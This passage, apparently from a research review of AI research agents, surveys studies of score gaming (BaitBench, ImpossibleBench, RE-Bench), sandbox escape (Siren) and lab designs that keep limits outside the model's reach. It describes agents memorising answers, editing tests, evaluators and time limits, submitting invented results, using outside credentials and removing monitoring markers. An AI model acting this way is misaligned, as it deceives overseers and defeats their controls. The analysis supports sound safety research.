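In the actual task, the measurements account for about 40 per cent of the variance in the target, the group (here, the oven) for another 40 per cent and noise for the remaining 20. A program that uses only the measurements has a typical error of at least 0.77 standard deviations (√0.6). A program that also used every oven's effect could reduce this to about 0.45 (√0.2). The fresh data come from new ovens, so a lookup of the old ovens' effects is useless there.

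A second task has near-copies of the test rows in the training data. In the third, every label is random, with even odds, so the expected accuracy of any program that doesn't cheat is 50 per cent, and the agent should report that there is no pattern to find.

Prasad and colleagues planned 180 runs for each of seven agents and had two language models judge the results. On average, the judges classed 57.1 per cent of runs as gaming. The rate was 82.5 per cent on the group task, 72.5 per cent with near-copies and 16.3 per cent with coin flips. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1 per cent. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8 per cent, but more than half of its runs contained no recorded experiments.

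Some of this is not cheating in the ordinary sense. If the bakery plans to keep its ovens, looking up each oven's average is good statistics. The basic instructions did not mention new groups, and the judges could count a program as gaming even if ordinary optimisation had led to it. The 57.1 per cent is better read as the share of runs that ended with a misleading score, whether or not the agent set out to mislead anyone.

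The figure also leaves out some rule-breaking. The instructions allowed agents to use the test answers only through the evaluator, but on the coin-flip task, agents frequently read the answers directly and used them to compare programs. The judges did not count this as gaming if the submitted program didn't exploit the answers and did no better than chance on fresh data.

Another model read what the agents had written in the 681 runs that both judges classed as gaming. In 43 per cent of them, the agent described the shortcut as a successful strategy, and in another 17 per cent it questioned whether the method was valid. Prasad and colleagues report some awareness in 92 per cent of the runs, but that figure includes general remarks about overfitting, which a programmer might make about almost any model.

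### The same loop with two coding agents

The shortcut in another 2026 test was an accident. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) needed a program for an app that checks people's memorisation of the Quran. The program had to work out from an imperfect transcript which verses a person had recited and where each began and ended. Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, had three runs each, with a limit of an hour or 30 experiments per run. The score was a sum of errors, so lower was better, and an empty program scored 2.0.

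Claude's programs averaged 0.078 and Codex's 0.007. The agents' scores were fairly close after 13 experiments, by which point every Claude run had stopped. Codex continued, and much of its later improvement came from writing the answers for particular recordings into the program. Its final programs contained between 19 and 41 verse numbers, and Claude's contained none. The count of verse numbers was mechanical and may include a few legitimate constants. Memorising was easy because the score came from the same recordings the agents were working on, and the error report printed the correct answer for each recording they got wrong.

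No rule forbade this. The instructions told the agents to continue until the budget ran out or about 15 experiments had brought no improvement. In every run, Claude stopped after at most four unsuccessful experiments, so Codex followed the written instructions more closely in this respect. Claude's programs were closer to what the researchers wanted, even though its scores were worse.

Askarbekuly and colleagues then ran a second study with four changes. They kept 107 of the 258 recordings for a hidden test, told the agents about it, removed the correct answers from the error reports, and isolated each run from the others. They isolated the runs because a Codex run had read another run's work through a shared code history, and Claude had twice saved notes for future runs.

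Codex's new programs contained no memorised answers. The study can't separate the effects of the four changes, but the hidden test made memorising useless and the shorter error reports made it harder. On the hidden recordings, Codex identified and divided the verses better than Claude, with an average error of 0.085 against 0.121. However, one of Codex's three programs mistook ordinary speech for recitation, which Claude's never did. Codex still tried hard to get a low score in the second study, but because memorising no longer helped, that effort produced programs that worked on new recordings.

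### When the instructions forbid gaming

If a model games a score because it misunderstands the task, an explicit rule should stop it. METR found that such instructions reduced gaming in some settings but did not reliably prevent it. In December 2025, a participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI safety, repeated the fine-tuning task with o3. The model gamed the score in all ten runs. Telling it that it had to do the training and could not copy an existing result made no difference, but adding the line "Any attempt on cheating will result in disqualification" reduced gaming to three runs in ten.

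A simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the result, because clearer instructions should have corrected it. The model seems instead to have responded to consequences, which is what Kenton and colleagues require of an agent. But the new line also called the behaviour cheating, and the model may have responded to that word more than to the threat. Replacing disqualification with a harmless consequence would help to separate the two explanations.

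BaitBench tested a rule on a larger scale, telling agents in half of the runs to reject any improvement that seemed to depend on leakage, duplicates or overlapping groups. The average rate of gaming fell only from 60.2 per cent without the rule to 54.0 per cent with it. The second figure is stronger evidence of disregard than the overall rate, because these agents had been told that the shortcuts did not count. The rule had more effect on what agents wrote. Among the runs where agents gamed the score both with and without the rule, the share in which they questioned their own method rose from 10 to 27 per cent, but they submitted the program anyway.

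Anthropic has run a similar comparison on tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, where a model should report that it can't succeed. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the tests, and *Reward Hacking* summarises the results. The table shows some of these results beside the BlueDot and BaitBench figures.

| Test | Model | Gaming without the added rule (%) | Gaming with it (%) |
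|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning task | o3 | 100 | 30 |
| BaitBench | GPT-5.4 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
| BaitBench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9 | 73.3 |
| BaitBench | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1 | 59.4 |
| Impossible coding problems | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Impossible coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0 | 37.5 |
| Impossible computer-use tasks | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Impossible computer-use tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0 | 31.6 |

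The effect of a rule against gaming varies widely between models. GPT-5.4 accounts for most of the average fall in BaitBench, and the rise for DeepSeek may be due to chance. When told not to game, Claude Opus 4.6 gamed fewer coding problems but more computer-use tasks.

Prohibitions worked better in *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta. The researchers wanted examples of gaming to test whether language models could detect it. In preliminary runs, agents rarely gamed the score when the instructions explicitly prohibited it, and the cases that did occur were of only a few types. To get enough variety, the researchers inserted artificial examples into the records of honest runs. These made up 128 of the 169 cases in the final collection.

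They don't report a rate, so "rarely" is hard to compare with BaitBench's 54 per cent. They were also looking for somewhat different behaviour, such as invented results, altered scoring code and training on test data. In many of BaitBench's gaming runs, an ordinary-looking program exploits a quirk of the data. An agent could obey a ban on fabrication and still treat exploiting such a quirk as allowed.

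Some cases may also have been missed. Runs in the finished collection had a median of 264 commands and a median of one offending command. The best detector, Claude Opus 5, scored 65 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed commands and false alarms.

### Stricter research procedures

Before they built BaitBench, Prasad and colleagues tried two existing research set-ups. In one, PostTrainBench, agents have to improve a small language model with few instructions beyond a list of rules. Agents cheated in none of the four runs with the full list. With four of the rules removed, they cheated in four of five runs, in several cases by training on the test questions.

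The other set-up, Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, requires the agent to log every experiment, including the failures, and drop any change that doesn't improve the score. None of these runs clearly cheated, even when the researchers set unreachable targets or said that funding depended on the result. When they added only the logging instruction to the looser version of PostTrainBench, cheating fell from two of three runs to none of three.

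Prasad and colleagues concluded that strict scientific instructions, together with scaffolding that limits agents' freedom, make cheating less likely. But their samples were tiny, and their main results are not encouraging. BaitBench borrowed its instructions from autoresearch, including the log and the rule for keeping changes, yet agents still gamed the score in most runs, perhaps partly because the harness did not enforce the procedure. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it did not help either. Among runs with at least one logged experiment, agents gamed the score in 55.6 per cent without this step and 56.3 per cent with it.

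The procedure may work best against obvious breaches, such as training on the test data. A log forces an agent to write down what it did, but it won't discourage the agent from using a method it is willing to report as a success. Autoresearch also gives an agent many small settings to adjust, so it can keep making honest changes and may have less reason to cheat.

### How often the newest models overstep

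Most of these tests concern a score, but the AI Scientist's time limit was a boundary. Anthropic's Siren test also concerns boundaries. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine jobs in deliberately weakened sandboxes and left something outside that would help, such as a file or login details. The job might be urgent, but the instructions never permitted leaving the sandbox. The test covers more than 1,700 scenarios and runs the models without the safeguards in Anthropic's products.

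Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* that the newest models reached outside their sandbox, or tried to, in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios. They rarely used what they found. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, puts the use of outside files or credentials at 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, compared with 3.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5.

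Siren has a narrower category for using outside resources without any reasonable grounds to think this was allowed. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) gives rates in this category of 25.8 per cent for Mythos 5, 12.7 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and between 0.6 and 1.6 per cent for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. A headline figure for "escape" could therefore be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about a third for models of the same generation.

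Gaming rates fell sharply across model generations, and training is a plausible cause. Anthropic's researchers think that training on examples and reinforcement learning tasks about respecting boundaries may have helped. The newer models may also be better at recognising when they are being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute about which explanation is right. Mythos 5.2 says it suspects a test more often than other recent Claude models do, so its low rates are weaker evidence about what it would do in ordinary use.

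Training can also increase gaming. If a scorer fails to detect a shortcut during reinforcement learning, training makes the model more likely to take it again. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that reducing this kind of gaming becomes harder as models advance, and that it was removing training environments that encouraged misaligned behaviour. There is evidence that unauthorised use of outside resources has fallen in recent Claude models, but it doesn't show that more training generally makes models safer.

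Real incidents are harder to turn into a rate. In the UK institute's test of hacking skills, Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 481 million transcripts found only four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. But the first stage of that scan found signs of internet access that warranted a closer look in only 9.2 million transcripts. Dividing four by 481 million would therefore mostly count runs in which the model had no opportunity to gain such access.

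### Beyond the 2024 incident

These tests fill many of the gaps left by the 2024 incident because the researchers repeated the tasks, stated rules in at least some runs and used newer models. Reinforcement learning played a much larger part in training o3 than the models behind the AI Scientist, so it is a plausible cause of the high rate on RE-Bench. But none of these tests compares one model before and after that training. The newer models are also better at programming, so some may game scores more often because they can find more ways to do it.

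Agents may turn to a shortcut when honest work stops raising the score. Codex did most of its memorising after its general improvements had slowed. In BaitBench, the rate of gaming fell from 70.7 per cent with 100 rows of data to 47.9 per cent with 100,000, where a genuine pattern is easier to learn. But this can't fully explain gaming, because the rate on the group task did not fall with more data. The shortcut in that task remained the easiest way to get a good score however much genuine data the agent had.

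A rule in the prompt might well have kept the AI Scientist to its time limit. In Siren, O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that describing the sandbox and its rules, and telling the model to stop and report when it lacked access, cut attempts to reach outside by 68 to 96 per cent, to a rate of about 2 per cent or less for the newest models. These models responded much better to a clear boundary than most of the BaitBench agents did to a warning about misleading scores. A two-hour limit is more like the sandbox boundary, because recognising that four hours is too long doesn't require judging whether a method is valid.

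## Systems that separate choosing experiments from running them

The instructions in BaitBench and Siren worked only when the model followed them. Some builders rely less on the model following instructions by having one model choose the experiments and people, fixed programs or a second model run them. A limit can then hold even if the model choosing the experiments misunderstands it.

### A tournament of hypotheses

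Google announced its AI co-scientist in February 2025. *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis and Natarajan, 2025) describes it as a "virtual scientific collaborator" built on the language model Gemini 2.0. A scientist gives it a research goal, and it returns hypotheses and proposals for experiments.

*AI Co-Scientist, an agent that generates research hypotheses, aiding drug discovery* describes a system of agents with different jobs. One writes proposals, another reviews them, and a third ranks them through a tournament of debates. A fourth then simplifies proposals, combines the highest-ranked ones or writes very different ones. A fifth looks for recurring criticisms and passes them to the agents that write and review.

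This is a loop, but no step in it runs an experiment. The bakery's model could compare arguments for 35 °C and 45 °C all night without heating the chamber. A proposal rises in the ranking because a language model judges the argument for it to be stronger, so a persuasive but wrong proposal could rank highly, and only a test outside the system would show that it was wrong.

In one case, Google's researchers asked a language-model system for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Experts chose five of the 30 highest-ranked proposals. People then tested the five drugs in the laboratory, and three killed leukaemia cells. These successes reflect the experts' judgement as well as the system's. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) treats the results as evidence about the drugs, not as a sign that the software can carry out experiments.

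### Robin's two rounds of drugs

The San Francisco laboratory FutureHouse presented Robin in May 2025. Robin also left the bench work to people, but it used their results to propose more experiments. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness.

Starting from the name of the disease, Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten possible causes, each with a laboratory test for drugs that might act on it. A language model ranked the ten by comparing them in pairs. The top-ranked proposal concerned the cells that support the retina and clear away its debris by swallowing it, a process called phagocytosis. Robin then read about 400 more papers, proposed 30 existing drugs that might make these cells swallow more, and ranked the drugs the same way.

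The researchers tested the top five drugs. For the test, they replaced the cell fragments Robin had suggested with fluorescent beads, which were easier to get. One drug, Y-27632, worked. Robin recommended a follow-up experiment to see which genes the drug affected, and its analysis showed a threefold rise in the activity of a gene that helps cells get rid of fats. Robin also proposed a second set of drugs, and the researchers tested ten. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

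There were therefore two rounds of drug tests, and the first prompted one follow-up experiment. The first round probably influenced the second, because both successful drugs block the same enzyme and Robin's case for ripasudil drew on the earlier results. However, Robin's first literature search had already found a paper in which Y-27632 helped these cells, so it might have chosen similar drugs anyway. A run with false results, like the one Gupta and colleagues tried, would help show whether the first round affected Robin's later choices.

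Ghareeb and colleagues call ripasudil a novel treatment for the disease, which is premature for a drug they had tested only on cells in a dish. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold compared with untreated cells in Robin's analysis, but 1.75-fold in a human analysis.

A gap that large need not mean that Robin was manipulating the results. Experts differ on which signals they count as coming from single living cells. Robin's data-analysis agent can also give different answers on the same data, so the researchers can run it ten times and combine the results. But Robin was measuring the success of drugs it had picked itself. A model that doesn't run the experiments can still influence the score if it does the measuring. A loop that repeatedly built on its most favorable analysis could drift as the bakery's camera did, even if no one touched the equipment.

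### A time limit with a ceiling

The system in *Closing the empirical loop*, from the Australian company Explore Science, had more freedom than Robin. It used more than 50 agents to design psychology studies, write the analysis code and produce finished papers. The researchers told it which tasks were available, and it chose the questions. It produced three studies of visual memory, the ability to rotate shapes mentally, and the vividness of mental images. The main results were negative; for example, people with more vivid mental images were no more influenced than others by what they had just seen.

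An agent wrote the code to set up the first study on Prolific, a website that recruits participants. A person then checked the settings and launched it for 288 people, and two experimenters monitored participants' messages. The other two studies reused its data to test their own hypotheses, even though the system had calculated that the third needed 566 participants. An agent evaluated each result to decide whether another experiment was needed, but with only one round of data collection, the system had little chance to show what it would do with that freedom.

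Most of the system's unsupervised work was data analysis, which took an average of eight and a half hours per study. During an analysis, the coding agent could set the time limit for its own programs, up to a maximum it could not raise. It had a good reason to adjust the limit, because some statistical models take much longer to fit than others.

In the AI Scientist, one editable number probably had to serve as both a setting and a rule. The Explore Science design uses two numbers, with the agent's own limit as the setting and a ceiling as the rule. In the bakery, the loop could set any proving time, but a timer on the wall cut the power after 60 minutes.

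A model that treats a time-out as a fault can then harmlessly fix it by raising its own limit, and the ceiling still stops a model that is trying to get more computing time. The system also lets an agent that can't make progress ask the researcher for guidance.

However, a ceiling restricts only what it measures. An agent limited to two hours per program may be able to run ten programs in a row, so a builder who cares about total computing time has to cap the total. Similarly, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that a system controlling physical equipment may combine individually permitted steps into an unsafe sequence, and concludes that emergency stops must be independent of the AI.

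Some laboratory systems set several limits that the model can't change. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), a person approves each series of experiments once, including its objective, method, samples and number of injections into the measuring instrument. The agent can then work through the series, but it can't exceed the approved number of injections, approve a new series, delete records or change the log of its own actions. The protected log matters almost as much as the limit on injections, because it lets people see what the agent tried to do. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026), people set the maximum voltage and power in advance, but they configured a separate safety agent to apply those limits.

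### Measuring the choice of experiments

If one model both designs an experiment and writes the code for it, a poor result could come from the design or the code. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) separated these tasks in *TasteVal* to measure what they call experimental taste, the skill of designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them.

TasteVal has eight open-ended tasks from AI research, such as choosing the data to train a language model or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it on a single H100 graphics processor and reports the results. The Researcher then designs another experiment, and the cycle repeats until it has used 40 hours of processor time or five days have passed. The Researcher can't run experiments itself or see the Coder's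 programs, and it never learns its score on the final test data. Two other models check the messages between the Researcher and the Coder.

Twenty-four human experts also took the Researcher's role, with at least two on each task. They had the same Coder and limits, and the best attempt on each task became the baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn then divided the processor time the expert needed to reach a given score by the processor time the model needed. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model 20, the model's "compute multiplier" would be 2.

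Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, at 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that rate, a model would match the expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. The figure covers only seven of the eight tasks because Opus 5.5 refused the other one. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months.

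The experts were still better at judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest of them began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single gain smaller than that variation. Another leading model, Claude Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. A repeat provides information, as the bakery's run at 45 °C does, but it does not raise the score. On this evidence, the model chose experiments more to raise the score than to learn from them.

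A side test measured how well models predict results when they don't choose the experiments. Models read a description of a new experiment and the earlier experiments and scores from the same run, then predicted the new score. The best models' error is about halfway between the error from repeating the last score and the minimum that random variation allows. Researchers can therefore test prediction, choice and execution separately, even when the same language model does all three.

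Dividing the work did not noticeably reduce the model's skill. Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 as the Researcher and 0.80 when it did everything itself, although the margin of error allows a sizeable difference in either direction. It seems possible to assess how well a model chooses experiments without giving it control of the computer.

The Researcher still had influence. It was instructed to get the highest test score it could, and the Coder would build what the Researcher described unless a monitor or the Coder itself objected. Every task prohibited training on the validation data, yet a third of the submissions that broke the rules did so by training on it. The Coder carried out that training, whether or not the Researcher suggested it. A separate executor, whether a language model or a laboratory technician, is a safeguard only if it refuses bad requests.

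### Connecting the model to the laboratory

Google's Co-Scientist at first only proposed experiments. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall, 2026) describes a later version that plans experiments, works with laboratory equipment and writes papers. In the materials tests, it worked with a semi-automated reactor that grows thin films from gases. It designed a safer way to make MXenes, a family of materials a few atoms thick. The product had a layered structure like that of MXenes, but its atomic structure still needs confirmation. The system also adapted recipes for three semiconductor films to the laboratory's equipment, and each recipe worked on the first attempt.

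The division between choosing and running experiments remained in some fields. The Japanese site TechFeed reports that people led the materials work, which took 25 rounds of human feedback, and that people and the system collaborated on the biology. The system worked alone only in computer science, where running an experiment means running a program. There it found a way of organising a model's reasoning that beat six leading models on a set of medical questions.

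*AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a closed loop for studying brewer's yeast at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. The system combines language models and automated reasoning with Eve, a robot scientist from the group of Ross King, who also built Adam. The researchers supply data on the yeast's genome and metabolism, along with the results of earlier studies. The system identifies questions and recommends experiments, which the robot carries out. It then evaluates the outcomes and revises its account of the yeast.

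King says human scientists are still essential for setting research priorities, interpreting the wider significance of results and overseeing the ethics. That gives them much looser control than a researcher who chooses five drugs from a list, because they direct the purpose of the research but not each experiment.

Many of the checks between the model and the equipment are now programs. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments for Ginkgo Bioworks' automated laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40 per cent. A program checked that each design was properly specified before the laboratory ran it. This kind of check can stop an incomplete design, but it cannot determine whether the experiment is a good idea.

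Google's VERID, described in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026), checks more than the form of an order. It keeps a digital copy of the workbench, including the position of the robot arm and the liquid in each container. 张 (2026) reports in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* that VERID checks for problems such as collisions and empty containers before the robot moves. People still review the plans and supervise the robot. In one series of tests, the system identified a molecule as an improvement, but a control experiment showed that the molecule did not recognise its target. The system changed its design rules, and the next round went better.

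That episode is a good argument for physical experiments. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) calls them the strongest grounding available to a research agent, because the experiment itself provides the verification. A program that can redefine the length of a list still can't make a molecule bind by editing a file. But a physical experiment can still produce a misleading score, since the molecule looked successful until someone or something added the control.

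### Why nobody has reported broken limits

There seem to be no reports of the original co-scientist, Robin, the psychology system or the Chalmers laboratory breaking a limit. This is probably partly because their designs worked. Robin could not extend an experiment that a person was running, and the psychology system's coding agent had no need to edit a limit it was allowed to adjust. The lack of reports is evidence that the arrangements are safe for these tasks, but only weak evidence of what the same models would do with more access.

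They also had few opportunities to break a limit. People tested 15 of Robin's drug candidates over two rounds, whereas FunSearch drew about a million programs from its model. The psychology system repeated the analysis and writing of one study five times, bringing its total to eight runs. If it broke a limit in 31 per cent of runs, there would be a 5 per cent chance of seeing no violations in eight (0.69⁸). That calculation also assumes that someone would have noticed each violation. The expert evaluators reviewed the finished manuscripts, which would not show whether an agent had tried to get past its ceiling.

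TasteVal provides stronger evidence because it checked for violations. An auditor based on Opus 5.5 could read every transcript and log, and people confirmed what it flagged. The auditor found no violations in the final submissions from four leading models. Opus 5.5 had none in 42 runs (six on each of seven tasks), so its true rate is unlikely to be above about 7 per cent if the auditor missed nothing and the runs were independent. But this result can't be credited mainly to the separation, because when Opus 4.8 did the whole job itself, its scored submission broke the rules in only 1 of 48 runs. Jaffe and Sherburn think careful prompts and well-designed tasks are part of the reason.

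Berkeley's A-Lab runs materials experiments overnight, and in 2023 its researchers reported that it had made dozens of new materials within days. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) recounts how they later corrected the paper, after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. The dispute was about results rather than a machine exceeding its limits, but outsiders can find a mistake in a published list of materials more easily than a refused command in a private log. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes the evidence for a full loop from hypothesis to experiment and back as "still often anecdotal". There is even less evidence about how such loops behave at their limits.

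Laboratories could learn more by publishing how many times their systems refused an agent's request. The agent in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* sometimes needs permission to start an injection directly. If it tries without permission, the software refuses, and the agent can prepare a form for a person to submit instead. An agent that usually prepared the form would be treating the refusal as a rule. If an agent kept looking for other ways to start the injection, that would be a cause for concern even if none of them worked, and a count of successful violations would leave out those attempts.

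## What the cases share and where they differ

Few builders publish counts of refused requests, so comparisons of their systems must rely mostly on the designs and on the incidents the builders chose to describe. In the table, "breaking a limit" includes gaming a score.

| Case | Who set the goal? | What does the selector maximise? | Do results change the next choice? | What could the system alter beyond the experiment? | What happened at an obstacle? |
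|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coscientist's yield game, 2023 | Researchers, in the prompt | Yield, judging by its choices | Probably | Nothing | The only obstacle was the answer format |
| FunSearch, 2023 | Researchers, in the evaluator | The evaluator's score | Yes, over many rounds | Data and memory that the evaluator used | Some programs interfered with the scoring |
| AI Scientist, 2024 | Builders, in the prompts | Unclear | Sometimes | A time limit, running processes, disk space | In some runs it tried to raise the limit |
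| Darwin Gödel Machine, 2025 | Researchers, in the benchmark | Mainly the benchmark score | Yes | The agents' own code, including records of tool use | One agent removed the markers a detector needed |
| AI co-scientist, 2025 | A scientist, in the request | A language model's opinion of the argument | No experiments in the loop | Nothing in the laboratory | No reported breach |
| Robin, 2025 | Researchers, by naming a disease | A language model's ranking | Probably, over two rounds | Its own analysis of the results | No reported breach |
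| Psychology system, 2025 | Researchers set the tasks, the system chose the questions | No formula | Little chance to, with one round of data | Its own time limit, up to a ceiling | No reported breach |
| o3 on RE-Bench, 2025 | METR, in the task | The task's score | Yes | In some runs, the clock used for scoring | It gamed the score in many runs |
| BaitBench agents, 2026 | Researchers, in the instructions | The public test score | Yes | Very little, as the evaluator was read-only | Most runs ended with a misleading score |
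| Autoresearch trials, 2026 | Researchers, in the instructions | The score, by a keep-if-better rule | Yes | Unclear | No clear cheating in a few runs |

People supplied the goal in every case, so the origin of the goal can't explain why only some systems broke limits. Differences in what the systems could alter explain this better. In Coscientist's game and the AI co-scientist, the model had nothing to tamper with, and the psychology system had a limit it couldn't change. But this explanation is partly true by definition, because a system can't break a limit it has no access to.

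### Closing the loop

The AI Scientist's time-limit edit best supports the view that feedback explains the behavior. The model proposed a longer limit after the harness sent it a message that the run had timed out, and without that message it would have had no error to fix.

The autoresearch trials fit the pattern worst. They were also closed loops, but Prasad and colleagues found no clear cheating in them, even under pressure. The trials had too few runs to rule out a low rate of cheating, but a closed loop evidently doesn't make it inevitable.

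Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured the effect of feedback directly. They changed the tests for coding problems to contradict the written descriptions, and told models to follow the descriptions. Any program that passed had therefore broken the instructions. On one set of problems, the average cheating rate was 33 per cent with a single submission and 38 per cent when models could submit several times and see which tests had failed.

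Extra feedback made cheating only slightly more common. But the single-submission version was not fully open-loop, because the agents could read the tests and run commands, so they could presumably try their programs before submitting them.

### Selecting by score

FunSearch fits this explanation best, since its harness kept programs that interfered with the evaluator and built new programs from them. Dharna and colleagues describe a similar failure in Rainbow Teaming, a search for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. The search kept the prompts that did best according to a classifier that judged whether each answer was unsafe. But it also found prompts so unusual that the classifier marked safe answers as unsafe, and the collection filled up with these useless prompts.

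The 2024 AI Scientist fits worst, because no rule selected the longer time limit on the basis of a better score. It also produced misleading scores without selection. Lu and colleagues found that a few of its ideas for improving a small language model leaked information to the model about the later text it was supposed to predict. That leak alone made the results look impressive. A single line of experiments can therefore run into a loophole, although selection can spread it once a program has used it.

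### Code the model can edit

The Darwin Gödel Machine is the clearest example of a breach that depended on editable code. Its agent removed the detector's markers by changing its own recording code. BaitBench fits this pattern least well because its agents got misleading scores from shortcuts in the data, without changing the read-only evaluator.

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) compared editable and locked evaluators on three machine-learning tasks. Agents tried to edit the evaluator in half of the runs where they could, and none obtained a false score when it was locked.

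This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the study used only two open models, one of them very small, and counted any change to the evaluation file as an attempt to tamper. It also used two agent designs, so a rate of one half could mean that one design always edited the file and the other never did. The locked version calculated scores from a clean copy, so edits to the evaluator would fail whatever the agents were inclined to do.

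Zhong and colleagues tested other ways of restricting access. Making the tests read-only helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing them. Other models cheated in more varied ways. On one problem, GPT-5 created an object that counted as equal to any piece of text, which let it pass two contradictory tests. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing, but models also solved fewer of the ordinary problems.

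A broader test in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) protected the scoring files, restricted what agents could read and checked their intermediate steps. Across 13 models, the rate of gaming fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, while task success barely changed. Restricting access can prevent many breaches, but only if the restrictions cover the shortcut a model would use.

### Reinforcement learning

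o3 on RE-Bench fits best here, since OpenAI had trained it heavily by reinforcement learning and it often gamed the score. FunSearch fits worst, because its developers used a fairly simple code model from 2023 and some of its programs still exploited the evaluator. According to *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards became a standard part of training only with DeepSeek-R1, which came after both FunSearch and the first AI Scientist.

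Thaman compared two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and initial training. DeepSeek-V3 then learned mainly from example answers, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero through reinforcement learning. V3 gamed 0.6 per cent of the tasks and R1-Zero 13.9 per cent. In one run, R1-Zero had to train a model and report the model's performance. It read the checking program, found that it never opened the model, and submitted an empty file along with invented results.

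The gap is large, but Thaman cautions that the two models differ in all of their later training, not only in reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were also trained partly with reinforcement learning, yet they gamed none of the standard tasks.

The behaviour that training rewards may matter more. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, used reinforcement learning to train one model, gpt-oss-20b, on coding tasks that rewarded gaming the evaluation. Its cheating rate on a set of impossible coding problems rose from 3 to 38 per cent. They also trained copies of the model, partly with reinforcement learning, to follow a set of rules that included never gaming an evaluation. Before any training that rewarded gaming, these copies cheated about as often as the original model on one coding test and less often on some simpler tasks. The copies still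 learned to cheat once training rewarded it.

### Too many changes at once

Each explanation fits some cases but not others, and the cases can't show which factor matters most because several changed together between 2023 and 2025. FunSearch let a simple model rewrite one short function. By 2025, builders were letting much more capable models, often trained with far more reinforcement learning, edit whole programs. Even two versions of one system can be hard to compare. Yamada and colleagues changed both the starting code and the search between versions of the AI Scientist, so if one version had broken more limits than the other, either change could have caused it.

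Each of the four factors can be present or absent, which gives 16 combinations, and the ten cases cover only some of them. The cases also differ in ways that none of the four explanations accounts for.

The wording of the instructions affected how often the models cheated. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on a set of impossible problems, and all four prompts said not to modify the tests. GPT-5's cheating rate ranged from 92 per cent with loose instructions to 1 per cent with a prompt that told it to stop and explain any faulty test. With the strictest prompt, o3 still cheated 33 per cent of the time.

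Another difference is whether the model has an acceptable way to give up. When models could flag a problem for a person and end the task, GPT-5's cheating rate on a harder set of tasks fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent. Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The AI Scientist did not have this option after a time-out, which may have contributed to its edits to the time limit as much as the loop did.

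Some differences between harnesses matter less. Prasad and colleagues ran two models in their makers' own coding tools and again in a shared tool, OpenCode. Gaming rose from 50.9 to 58.0 per cent for GPT-5.4 and fell from 71.1 to 67.0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but either change could be due to chance.

### How much one incident should count

A reader can use Bayes' rule to judge whether the AI Scientist was pursuing a result despite its limit or merely repairing an error. The reader multiplies the prior odds of the first account against the second by how many times more likely the evidence is under the first. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates.

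The initial odds that the system was pursuing a result might be 1 to 4, a probability of 20 per cent. If a system pursuing a result is twice as likely to edit the limit as one repairing an error, the edit raises the odds to 2 to 4, or 33 per cent. The edit is a reason to take the more worrying account seriously, but error repair is still more likely.

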